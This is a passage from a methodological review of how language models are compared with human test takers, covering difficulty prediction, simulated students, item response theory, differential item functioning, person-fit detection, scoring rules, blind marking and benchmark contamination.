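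Li and colleagues then checked whether the models had rated the items they got wrong as more difficult. When one wrongly answered item and one correctly answered item were picked at random, the wrongly answered one had the higher difficulty rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They concluded that models can't recognise their own limits. But the models had rated difficulty in general, and the researchers compare those ratings elsewhere with students' results. A model that correctly judged a question to be hard for students but easy for itself would score badly on this check. The 56% result shows only a weak relation between the items a model gets wrong and the items it rates as hard for students. To test whether models can recognise their own limits, researchers would have to ask them how likely they are to be right.

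Models may also contain more information about difficulty than they express in their answers. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) recovered human difficulty ratings from the internal activity of 60 models more successfully than it recovered model-based ratings. However, in its main comparison, the human ratings are for American contest problems and the model-based ratings are for simpler school word problems, so the different problems may explain part of the gap.

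Predicting an item's discrimination, or how well it separates strong students from weak ones, is even harder. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 42 models to do this for each of the 793 Cambridge reading items, using four versions of the prompt, for a total of 168 sets of predictions. Among items at the same level of English, the median correlation between predicted and actual discrimination was 0.012. The highest was 0.172, which is partly due to luck because it is the best of 168 results.

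The researchers had more success with the models' answers than with the models' opinions. They checked whether the models that solved a given item also tended to solve the other items at that level, as a test maker would with students. This gave a correlation of 0.231, which came from differences between models, since strong models solved items that weak ones missed.

The study also shows that pooling items from different levels can be misleading. Items for intermediate learners discriminate better on average than those for advanced learners, so predicting discrimination from level alone gives a correlation of 0.266 over the whole set, higher than the 0.255 from the 42 models' answers. Difficulty also rises with level, so part of the 0.31 that Li and colleagues report for the Cambridge items may reflect differences between the levels. Both Kangaroo studies avoided this problem by analysing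 each grade or level separately.

### Imitating students

If models could make the mistakes that students make, test makers could try out new questions on them at little cost. But simply telling a model to act as a weak student rarely works. In Li and colleagues' tests, such instructions typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues asked 42 models to play students of low, medium and high ability, and only 8 produced scores in the right order.

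More detailed instructions can work much better. Acquaye and colleagues gave ten models descriptions of what students at each of NAEP's four achievement levels can do, and had them play classes of 300 students with a realistic mix of levels. They then compared the percentage of simulated students who solved each item with the percentage of real students who did. Gemma-2-27b, a small model from Google, reached a correlation of 0.78 for grade 12. Averaging three Gemma models gave correlations of 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

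The paper emphasises that models with weaker mathematics imitated students better. The Gemma-2 models solved only 72% to 74% of the items when answering normally, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% and had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. It seems plausible that a model that finds the problems easy would be bad at imitating students who struggle with them. But the pattern is irregular. Llama-3-8b solved 81% of the items, fewer than Qwen, and was among the worst imitators, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.44. Gemma-3-27b solved 83% and was among the best. Being a Gemma model explains these results at least as well as being weak at mathematics does.

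Stronger models can also imitate students well if the prompt explains exactly what the student can't do. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. They divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, and gave each simulated student a list of the skills it had or lacked. A student who can't borrow should fail a problem like 3¼ − 1¾ but may still solve 3¾ − 1¼.

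Without these profiles, even Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different sets of answers for 536 simulated students. With them it produced 133, compared with 267 from the real students. For Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode, the Spearman correlation with the real difficulties rose from 0.24 to 0.86 with profiles, and to 0.90 when the mix of profiles matched the real students. The same model did worse with its reasoning mode off.

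With only fifteen items, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.72 to 0.97. Fraction subtraction also divides unusually neatly into separate skills. The profiles give the model much of what determines which items are hard, so the result shows that it can predict the consequences of a missing skill, but not that it can predict which skills students tend to lack. To get the correlation of 0.90, the researchers took the mix of profiles from the same students' answers, which test makers wouldn't have for a new test.

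A simulated class can also match the real percentages without making the same mistakes. Acquaye and colleagues found that the most popular wrong answer among simulated students was also the most popular among real students on only 31% to 47% of the items, depending on the model. For items with four options, picking a wrong option at random would match a third of the time, not 25% as the paper assumes, because only three of the options are wrong. The worst models were therefore no better than chance. Säuberli and colleagues found a similar weakness when models were not asked to simulate students. On most sets of items, no model predicted students' choices significantly better than a baseline that treated all the wrong options as equally attractive.

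## Putting students and models on one measurement scale

Haller et al. and Srivatsa et al. placed models on the PISA scale or among American students by estimating each model's ability from item difficulties based on students' answers. This is justified only if the items have the same order of difficulty for models as for students, with about the same gaps between them. Otherwise, a model's place on the scale depends on which items are in the test.

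### What a single ability number requires

The Rasch formula assumes that every item separates strong test takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter formula drops this assumption:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. As in the Rasch formula, a test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 88% if a is 2 but only 62% if a is 0.5.

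The higher an item's a, the more a correct answer on it raises the ability estimate. In the invented class of five, Ben solved items 1 and 2 and Carla solved items 1 and 3. If item 3 has a higher a than item 2, Carla gets the higher ability estimate, though their totals are equal. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates in this way. If the values of a come from students and don't hold for models, the difference between the two models' estimates may mean nothing.

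For one number to mean the same thing in both groups, each item must have the same a and b for models as for students, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. One ability must also be enough to explain the answers. If a test needs both calculation and diagram reading, two test takers with opposite strengths can get the same total even though their chances of answering correctly differ on nearly every item. Finally, among test takers of equal ability, answers to different items must be unrelated. This fails if a mistake on one item carries over to the next. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the statistical methods, warns that the usual interpretation of the numbers depends on such assumptions, which researchers need to check.

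Total scores can't provide that check. In *Checking Equity*, Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues (2017) simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose totals on a 20-item test had exactly the same distribution, although two of the items worked differently for men and women. On a real physiology test, men averaged 12.7 out of 20 and women 11.9, but no item worked differently for men and women with the same total.

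### Testing one item at a time

An item shows differential item functioning, or DIF, when people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having the same overall ability. Test makers normally use DIF analysis to look for items that are unfair to women, say, or to students who are still learning the language of the test. One common method is a logistic regression, fitted separately to each item:

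ln(P / (1 − P)) = β0 + β1R + β2G + β3(R × G)

P is the chance of a correct answer. The left side is its log-odds, which is 0 when P is 50% and rises with P. R is the rest score, the number of other items the test taker got right, which stands in for ability. G is 0 for a student and 1 for a model.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| β0 | The log-odds for a student with a rest score of zero |
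| β1 | How much each further correct answer elsewhere on the test raises the log-odds |
| β2 | The gap between a model and a student who both have a rest score of zero |
| β3 | How much that gap changes with each further correct answer |

Suppose β0 is −3, β1 is 0.25, β2 is −2 and β3 is zero. A student with a rest score of 16 has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of answering correctly. A model with the same rest score has log-odds of −1, or a 27% chance. Because β3 is zero, the model's log-odds are 2 lower than the student's at every rest score, which is called uniform DIF. If β3 were 0.2, the model's log-odds would be 1 lower at a rest score of 5 and 1 higher at 15. In the two-parameter formula, a non-zero β2 alone corresponds to a different b for models, and a non-zero β3 corresponds to a different a.

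### Chemistry students and six chatbots

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, applied this test to students and chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students took as practice for their matriculation exam, and the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people took. Both were multiple choice and included some pictures. The researchers tested an older and a newer chatbot from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5. They gave each chatbot the test as a PDF 20 times, in separate sessions, and asked for a list of final answers. They then sampled from the larger group to get about ten students for every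 chatbot run. The published chemistry percentages are consistent with a total of 96 runs, or 16 per chatbot rather than 20.

On the chemistry test, students averaged 71% and chatbots 76%. The averages are close, but the results for single items are not. These are the ten items that the logistic test flagged, with the explanation that two chemistry experts gave for each:

| Item | Students | Chatbots | The experts' explanation |
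|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Students think of salt as made of atoms instead of ions |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Keeping track of a solution's concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Applying conservation of matter to the whole experiment |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
| 5 | 92% | 80% | None given |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Diagrams of particles that rely on unstated conventions |
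| 7 | 97% | 67% | The same |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | A long gas calculation, with wording that applies only to gases |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | A hint in the wording that gas volumes can be compared directly |
| 22 | 66% | 24% | None given |

Item 6 was 2.7 log-odds units easier than item 16 for students but 2.5 units harder for chatbots. A scale that gives each item the same difficulty for both groups cannot reproduce both results, whatever the groups' abilities.

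The choice of items could therefore decide which group scores higher. On the four flagged items that favour chatbots, the chatbots average 89% and the students 46%. On the six that favour students, the chatbots average 50% and the students 85%. A test maker could put either group well ahead by using more or fewer diagrams, even if every question were fair.

### Opposite labels from two methods

Zeinfeld and colleagues also used the Mantel–Haenszel method, an older and simpler DIF test. It sorts test takers into bands by rest score, compares the two groups' odds of answering the item correctly within each band, and averages the results into one odds ratio. This method flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 quantitative items, while the logistic test flagged 10 of each.

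All 20 items flagged by both methods have opposite labels. Item 6, for example, favours students under the logistic test and chatbots under the Mantel–Haenszel method. The researchers treated this as a disagreement between the methods. They describe items 6 and 7 as favouring chatbots after accounting for ability, even though students scored higher.

Such a reversal is possible in principle but implausible here. Students' odds of solving item 6 are about 12 times the chatbots'. The chatbots have slightly higher totals on average, so matching the groups by ability should make the chatbots look worse on this item. The Mantel–Haenszel labels also contradict the raw percentages on all 17 chemistry items flagged by that method, whereas the logistic labels match the raw percentages on all ten items flagged by the logistic method.

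The simplest explanation is a reversed label. According to R Documentation's *Mantel-Haenszel DIF method*, the function the researchers used requires the user to specify which group is being tested against the baseline. Specifying the students instead of the chatbots would invert every odds ratio. The paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm this, but swapping the Mantel–Haenszel labels makes the two methods agree on the direction of all 20 items.

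### What the placebo runs could detect

To see how often the methods flag items by chance, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen groups of 60 students and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Since this compared students with other students, any flag was a false alarm.

On the quantitative test, the logistic method raised no false alarms, while the Mantel–Haenszel method raised 67 in 2,000 item checks, or 3.4%. The researchers called Mantel–Haenszel too noisy to rely on, although a test at the 5% significance level is expected to raise some false alarms. On the chemistry test, the logistic method raised at least 31 false alarms, compared with at most 28 for Mantel–Haenszel.

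Most of the logistic method's false alarms came from items 5, 9 and 10, which over 90% of students solved. Success on these items barely correlated with success on the rest of the test (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). The researchers therefore recommend using the logistic method only on items whose correlation with the rest of the test is at least 0.20 among students. This rule removes item 5 from the flagged items but doesn't affect the contrast between items 6 and 16.

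The logistic test can also miss large differences. Item 20 has the third-largest gap on the chemistry test, with 55% of students and 100% of chatbot runs correct, yet neither method flagged it. When one group makes no mistakes, its odds of success are infinite, which may have distorted the calculation.

### Six chatbots are not 96 examinees

The placebo groups consisted of 60 different students, and the chatbot group of six programs, each counted many times. Repeated runs of one program mostly show how consistent it is.

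If the 96 runs were independent, the chatbots' 48% on item 6 would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If each chatbot always gave the same answer, the effective sample size would be six, and the standard error would be about 20 points. Three chatbots that always solved the item and three that never did would average 50%, close to the observed 48%. The large gaps are probably real for these six chatbots, but the significance tests greatly overstate how well those gaps would generalise to other chatbots. A stricter placebo test would pick six students at random, copy each one's answer sheet 16 times, and count how many items the methods then flagged.

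Pooling old and new versions adds to the problem because the chatbots' scores form two clusters, one for each generation, and an average over all six may describe neither. For example, the 48% on item 6 could mean that the older versions failed on the diagram and the newer ones had no trouble with it. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked their method on the older versions alone, but their item percentages cover all six. They also warn of possible contamination in the newer versions.

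Clustered abilities can also distort the item response models that researchers fit to benchmarks. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 sets of conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

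Adding more models doesn't help much if they are near copies of each other. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted the two-parameter formula to 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but these covered only 50 combinations of model family and size. Item difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99, which suggests that they are stable for models like those on the leaderboard. But each half contained models closely related to those in the other, so the result doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new model family, let alone for students.

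### Matching without a neutral yardstick

DIF analysis compares test takers with equal rest scores, but the other items that make up those scores may also work differently for groups as different as students and chatbots. A chatbot and a student who both got 16 of the other items right may have used quite different abilities to do so.

Test makers usually deal with this by removing flagged items from the matching score and repeating the analysis, or by matching only on items they already trust. Either approach works well when a few items are faulty and the rest behave alike. But on the chemistry test, nearly half the items were flagged. On the remaining 12, chatbots average 85% and students 73%, a lead of 12 points instead of 5. The 12-point lead isn't necessarily the right one, because those items include number 20, and nothing outside the test determines which items should be used for matching.

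The method also can't detect a difference that affects every item equally. If the chatbots had seen the whole test in training and this made each item easier by the same amount, they would appear to have higher ability.

### Reading the flagged items

The two experts' explanations are reasonable but hard to test. They knew which group each item favoured before they analysed it, and they didn't examine the unflagged items, some of which may also contain diagrams or subtle wording without giving chatbots any trouble. They thought long calculations were a weakness of chatbots, yet chatbots did far better than students on item 16, which also involves several steps. They don't discuss item 22, on which the chatbots did worst.

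Items 14 and 15 may not be independent evidence either. The experts say an error in the first calculation can carry over into the second. When it does, the answers are linked by more than ability, and scoring both items partly counts the same mistake twice.

A flagged item may still belong on the test. Martinková and colleagues describe a question about childhood illnesses on a Czech medical school admission test. Women did better on it than men with similar overall results, which experts thought was because Czech women spend more time with children. They kept the item because doctors need that knowledge. Similarly, reading a diagram of particles is part of chemistry, so removing item 6 to get a tidier scale would also remove some of what the test is meant to measure.

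### Chatbots as badly fitting students

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis checks whether items work differently across groups. Person-fit analysis checks whether a test taker's answers follow the usual pattern, and examiners use it to look for cheating. For example, a student who solves the hardest items but misses the easiest may have copied some answers.

One person-fit statistic counts the pairs of items in which the test taker solved the harder item and missed the easier one. In the invented class, Ben solved the two easiest items, so he has no such pairs. Dev solved items 2 and 4, so he has three of the four pairs possible for someone with two correct answers. The model missed only item 2, so it has two of the three pairs possible with three correct answers.

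*Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2024) calculated this and three related statistics for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study used the same chemistry test and 20 quantitative items from the entrance exam, and ran each chatbot 20 times. When chatbot runs made up 5% of the test takers, the chatbots fitted significantly worse than the students in all 24 comparisons.

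When chatbots made up 25% of the sample, most of the differences were no longer significant. The researchers ranked the items by difficulty using students and chatbots together, so a larger share of chatbots moved the ranking closer to the chatbots' own. Having only 60 students instead of 380 also made differences harder to detect. The chatbots differed from each other too. GPT-4o had the most distinctive pattern on the chemistry test and Gemini did on the entrance exam, so there may be no single "model scale" to compare with the student scale.

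*Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (Sorenson and Hanson, 2024) used the Rasch formula to look for ChatGPT's answers on 20 university exams. One of its statistics, outfit, takes the squared difference between each answer (1 or 0) and its predicted chance of being correct, divides this by the variance expected from chance, and averages the results over the items. The average should be about 1. A wrong answer to an item with a 95% predicted chance of success contributes 19 to the sum, while a correct answer contributes only 0.05, so a few surprising mistakes can dominate the average.

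Sorenson and Hanson could not readily identify ChatGPT at first from its average score, estimated ability and outfit statistic. It stood out once they set the ability scale using only the questions most students got right, and then refitted the rest. According to a press release from Florida State University, where the research took place, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard one right.

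The release also overstates the detection's accuracy, describing it as almost 100%. With the threshold low enough to catch every ChatGPT run, the method wrongly flagged up to 10% of students on most of the exams. Some students therefore fit the student scale about as badly as ChatGPT does. Strugatski and Alexandron note that a learning disability, for instance, can produce an unusual pattern of answers. Poor fit is a good reason to distrust a test taker's ability estimate, but, like a low correlation with student difficulty, it is weak evidence that the test taker reasons differently.

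Säuberli and colleagues also compared their AI models' confidence with NAEP's item response model, a three-parameter formula that includes a minimum chance of guessing correctly. The formula's predictions for an average student correlated almost perfectly with the actual percentages of students who solved the items. The AI models' confidence mostly had a low correlation with those percentages, even after the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to match students' answers on the same items.

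Researchers can always calculate a model's position on a human scale, even if the scale doesn't suit the model. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) did this with a questionnaire that had four response categories and separate parts on PCs and mobile devices. On the PC part, people averaged 0.31 units and language models 2.72. People chose the lowest category in 21.5% of their answers and the models in 0.18%. A developer with only the models' answers would have merged the two lowest categories and written harder items, but the human answers showed that the questionnaire also needed easier ones.

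### Whether people and models share a structure

A more general test of measurement invariance uses factor analysis, which explains the answers to many items by a few underlying traits. Each answer is modeled as an intercept plus a loading multiplied by the trait, plus noise. The loading shows how strongly the item depends on the trait. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains that invariance comes in degrees. Configural invariance requires only that the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and strong invariance adds equal intercepts. Without strong invariance, a difference in average scores may come from the items instead of the trait.

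The most direct tests of invariance use personality questionnaires, not school exams, and the evidence against it is strong for the models of 2023. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the loadings estimated from models' answers differed substantially from those estimated from people's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. The usual five personality factors fitted their answers very badly, even where the answers seemed reliable by the standard measure. A model's answers can therefore look reliable even when the questionnaire isn't measuring the intended trait.

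The best contrary evidence comes from models that imitate particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) gave models information about real participants, such as demographics or answers from other experiments, and had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Under a range of conditions, the answers from Google's Gemma-4-31B-it grouped the items as people's answers do, with no items dropped. DeepSeek V4-Flash's answers often did so after the researchers dropped one item. Qwen 3.5 Plus did worse and failed completely in one condition.

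These results show that models can reproduce the structure of human answers. But configural invariance is too weak to justify comparing scores, and a model imitating a person isn't showing its own traits. The finding provides little evidence about a model solving chemistry problems as well as it can.

For tests of knowledge, Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024), in *Do great minds think alike?*, put people and AI systems into one model with several abilities instead of one. They used records of 155 experienced players of Quizbowl, a trivia game whose clues get easier as the question goes on, and ran about 70 AI systems on the same questions. Each test taker has a skill on each of five dimensions, and each question has a difficulty on each dimension and a set of weights that add up to 1:

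P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ weight × (skill − difficulty)))

The sum runs over the dimensions. Suppose there are only two, recalling facts and interpreting clues, and that all difficulties are zero. A system with skills of 2 and −1 has an 85% chance on a question that is 90% about facts and a 33% chance on one that is 90% about interpretation. A person with skills of −1 and 2 has a 33% chance on the first question and an 85% chance on the second. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, they would have the same expected score, much as the students and chatbots got similar averages on the chemistry test.

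Gor and colleagues found roughly this contrast. People did better on questions with indirect clues that required an intuitive leap, while large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B did better at recalling specific events and places. The exact profiles depend on how the researchers prepared the data. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined many of them into artificial players who answered by majority vote. They also assumed that anyone who answered correctly after an early clue would also have answered correctly after every later one, which makes the human answers look more consistent than they were.

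Measuring several abilities resolves the contradiction between items like numbers 6 and 16, because they can depend on different skills. But it no longer gives a single ranking, so anyone who wants to rank a model among students has to decide how much each skill should count. The mix of items on an existing exam sets those weights by default.

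## Experiments on test conditions, scoring rules and prior exposure

A model and a student who answer the same items rarely do so under the same conditions. The student has a time limit, may leave an item blank, and normally has not seen the items before. The model usually has no time limit, has to choose an answer, and may have been trained on the items. Researchers can find out how much one of these differences matters by varying that condition while keeping the items the same.

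### Viewing conditions

*HumanVQA* did this for questions about pictures. Its researchers took 96 items from each of ten image benchmarks, 960 in total, and tested 153 adults. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds, generally too briefly to move their eyes, or for as long as they wanted. They read the question either only after the image or before it as well. To make the benchmarks comparable, the researchers cut every item down to two options for all but 33 of the participants. The 100 people who took this version online had these scores:

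| | Question only after the image | Question before the image as well |
|---|---|---|
| Image shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Image shown for as long as they wanted | 75.8% | 81.0% |

Every item appeared in all four conditions, so the 14-point spread comes from the conditions, not the items. On one benchmark, RealWorldQA, the spread was 24 points. Knowing the question in advance added 5 points when people had time to search the image, but less than 2 when they didn't.

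The researchers also ran 20 models on the same items. Thirteen beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those who read the question first and then looked for as long as they wanted. Whether the other seven of those thirteen count as better than humans depends on the viewing condition, which most benchmark reports leave out. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in every condition. The choice of condition matters most for models in the middle of the range, as does the choice of cohort in the Kangaroo comparisons.

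These participants were adults fluent in English rather than a student cohort. Most were recruited through Prolific, a marketplace for paid research participants, and the items didn't come from school exams. Exams also don't limit viewing of a diagram to 80 milliseconds. The condition closest to an exam gave the question first and allowed unlimited viewing, so the 14 points are not an estimate of the error in a typical student baseline.

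The 33 remaining participants answered 192 of the items with their original options, usually four. In the easiest condition, their accuracy on these items was 57.8%, compared with 73.6% when there were only two options. Guessing explains nearly all of the drop. If people know the answer to a share k of the items and guess the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 73.6%, so k is about 47%. With four options, the same people would score about 47% + 53%/4, or 60%. Researchers who change the answer format for a model therefore also need a new human baseline. PISA-Bench had none for the items to which it added options.

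The other result concerns what people can see. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, has a published human score of 98.95%. The participants in *HumanVQA* scored at most 60.6% on a sample of its items, where guessing between two options would give 50%. They could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. A model that received the full image could score higher without reasoning better. The researchers recommend letting people zoom, or stating that the display limited the human score.

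Models can't supply the missing baselines by imitating people in a given condition. The researchers asked 12 models to predict, for instance, what a person would answer after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The instructions changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers but brought them no closer to people's actual answers.

### Wrong answers and blanks

Scoring rules can change a student's result as much as viewing conditions did, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose a student takes a 30-question test with five options per question, gets 15 right and 6 wrong, and leaves 9 blank.

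| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all items | 15/30 | 50% |
| One-fifth credit for each blank | (15 + 9/5)/30 | 56% |
| Share of items attempted | 15/21 | 71% |

A model that answers every question and gets 18 right scores 60% under all three rules. That is higher than this student's score under two of the rules and lower under the third.

Torres-Camps and colleagues used the one-fifth credit for the Catalan students, who lose marks for wrong answers. The models had to answer every question, so the credit gives students the average mark they would have earned by guessing blindly.

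The rule also has a convenient property. If a contest deducts a quarter of an item's value for a wrong answer, a blind guess among five options gains nothing on average, since 1/5 − (4/5 × 1/4) = 0. With R right, W wrong and B blank out of 30, the credited score can be rewritten as

R + B/5 = 6 + 0.8 × (R − W/4)

Without the extra points for harder items, the one-fifth credit would therefore rank students in the same order as a quarter-point deduction. The example student would have 15 − 6/4 = 13.5 points after the deduction, and 6 + 0.8 × 13.5 = 16.8, the total in the table.

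The credit is too small for a student who could have ruled out some options. If the student in the example could have eliminated two options on each of the nine blank items, guessing would have earned three more correct answers on average, for a score of 60%, the same as the model that got 18 right. Cautious students lose the most, because a 40% chance of being right makes an item worth answering even with a quarter-point deduction.

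The study gave students a fifth of a mark for a blank answer, but gave models no credit when its program found no option in their reply. MoonDream, a small open model, scored 8.9% in English, less than half of what random choice would give, because it often didn't follow the required format. This hardly affects capable models, but a score below 20% reflects a model's ability to follow the format more than its ability in mathematics.

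The American averages in SMART-840 seem to follow the third rule, since Cherian and colleagues divided by the number of attempts and a blank presumably does not count as one. If the students left 10% of the questions blank, their average of 64.2% means they solved about 58% of the whole test. If they left 20% blank, they solved about 51%. They would have had to leave about a third blank for their share of all questions to fall to GPT-4o's 42.4%.

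It seems unlikely that children left so many answers blank, because the American contest doesn't deduct points for wrong answers. A child with a minute left can only gain by guessing the remaining answers at random, though some younger children may not think of it or may run out of time. GPT-4o probably scored below the average entrant over the five years, even if the published gap is too large.

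Dividing correct answers by attempts also distorts comparisons between items. Students tend to skip items they find hard, so those who answer a hard item are probably better than average, which makes the item look easier than it is. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and blank answers to each item would let readers apply whichever scoring rule suits their question.

### Blind marking

Markers who know that a machine wrote an essay or short answer may grade it more harshly or more generously. Researchers can prevent this by mixing the model's answers with students' scripts.

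For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted exam scripts written by GPT-4 at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. They used 33 fake student accounts to submit 63 scripts in five undergraduate psychology modules, alongside 1,134 real ones. They changed the model's answers only by deleting reference lists and adding some formatting. The markers, who did not know about the study, raised concerns about four of the 63 scripts and mentioned AI in only two of those cases.

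GPT-4's grades averaged about 5 percentage points, or just over half a degree class, above the students'. Only 16% of student scripts scored higher than the median GPT-4 script in the same module. GPT-4 did worse than most students only in the one final-year module. That module had just three GPT-4 scripts, so the result is weak evidence that the model does poorly on advanced work.

The paper also reports an 83.4% chance that the GPT-4 scripts in a module would have a higher median than an equal number of randomly chosen student scripts. This isn't the chance that a single GPT-4 script would beat a single student script. GPT-4's median was higher nearly every time in four modules and 19% of the time in the final-year module. The overall figure is close to the unweighted average of the five modules' figures, which would give the module with three GPT-4 scripts as much weight as those with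 16.

Blind marking kept the markers' expectations from affecting the grades, but it could not control how the students worked. They took the exams at home, with two and a half hours for short answers or eight hours for an essay, and could use their notes and the internet. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some students also used AI. The student baseline may therefore include AI-assisted work, so the gap between GPT-4 and unaided students could be larger or smaller than 5 points.

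Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) controlled the students' test conditions much more tightly in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. They gave a mock exam with three essay questions to 42 law students and practitioners who were preparing for the Thai bar examination. These participants had three hours under supervision, wrote by hand and could not use electronic aids. Eight models answered the same questions without tools or access to documents. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet and shuffled all the booklets. The three examiners, who had written the questions, did not know that any candidate was a model.

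The models averaged 13.12 points out of 30 and the humans 12.04. With so few models and such varied scores, the standard error of this difference is about 2 points, so the study doesn't show that either group was better. The models' average also depends on which models the researchers chose. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20, one point below the best human, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8.

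The paper states that two of the eight models reached the usual pass mark of 15, compared with 15 of the 42 humans. Its results show that three models did, because GPT-5.4 Pro also passed with a score of 16. This makes the pass rates 37.5% for the models and 35.7% for the humans, so the paper's suggestion that models could be said to underperform on this measure is based on a miscount.

Blinded examiners can still disagree. Each examiner marked one question for all 50 candidates, and the other two independently marked five candidates' answers to it. On three answers about a company director's authority, one examiner gave 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, and the others gave between 6 and 8. The answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. The official marking rules allow at most 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7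 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but don't specify which applies when the decisive section is missing.

Such disagreements can matter more than the difference between models and humans. If the strict examiner had marked all three questions, the five candidates would have averaged 14 points, just below the pass mark. With either of the other examiners, they would have averaged about 19.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also had 26 models mark the same 15 answers. On the three disputed answers, 22 models gave marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. This agreement doesn't prove that the lenient examiners were right. If a model marks both the students' and the models' answers, its leniency affects both groups. But if a strict human examiner produced the student baseline and a lenient model marks the AI answers, the AI will look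 better than it is.

### Contamination and newly released papers

The Thai examiners avoided contamination by writing new questions. Most benchmarks reuse published exam papers. One way to check whether models have seen these papers is to compare results on an old one and a new one, but one year's paper may be harder than another's. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used student results to correct for differences in difficulty.

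Researchers compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that helps select the US olympiad team. For example, if the score needed to beat 90% of contestants was 60% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, a model that scored 50% on the 2025 paper should have scored about 60% on the 2024 one. If it scored 75% instead, the extra 15 points suggest that it had seen some of the older problems. The human baseline is used here to measure how difficulty changed, so it doesn't matter much that AIME contestants aren't typical teenagers.

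Many models scored higher on the 2024 exam than expected from their 2025 results, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher than expected. The differences were much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is less well known and so perhaps less common in training data.

The evidence against QwQ-Preview is strong, but the evidence against the other models is less certain. Each year's AIME has 30 problems across its two papers. If a model solves 70% of such problems, the gap between its scores on two sets of 30 has a standard error of about 12 points, so a gap of 10 to 20 points in one model could be luck. Finding such gaps in several models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same problems. The method also assumes that a paper that is easier for students is easier for models by the same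 amount, but difficulty for students only weakly predicts difficulty for models.

Checking test questions against training data gives more direct evidence of prior exposure. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with DAPO, a public set of mathematics problems used to train models. Fifty-three overlapped with DAPO, and two more with the researchers' validation data. Removing all 55 left only two of the 30 problems from 2022 and four of the 30 from 2023, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025. However, *Seirênes* (2026) warns that the 2024 problems may overlap with competition problems in NuminaMath, another source of training data.

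Whether a test counts as new depends on when the model was released. *Seirênes* used the February 2025 AIME as a clean test of a Qwen model released in September 2024. For Qwen models released in August 2025, it used contests from February 2026 instead. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, above the 84.4% reported for the top 1% of contestants, but OpenAI released the model six months after the contest, so the questions may not have been new to it.

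An exam that no model could have seen may still contain familiar problems. Balunovic and colleagues searched online for the 2025 problems and found similar versions of eight from the AIME and one from the Harvard-MIT tournament. Most were among the easier problems, and the researchers think the overlap made little difference to the results.

### Altered items and practice papers

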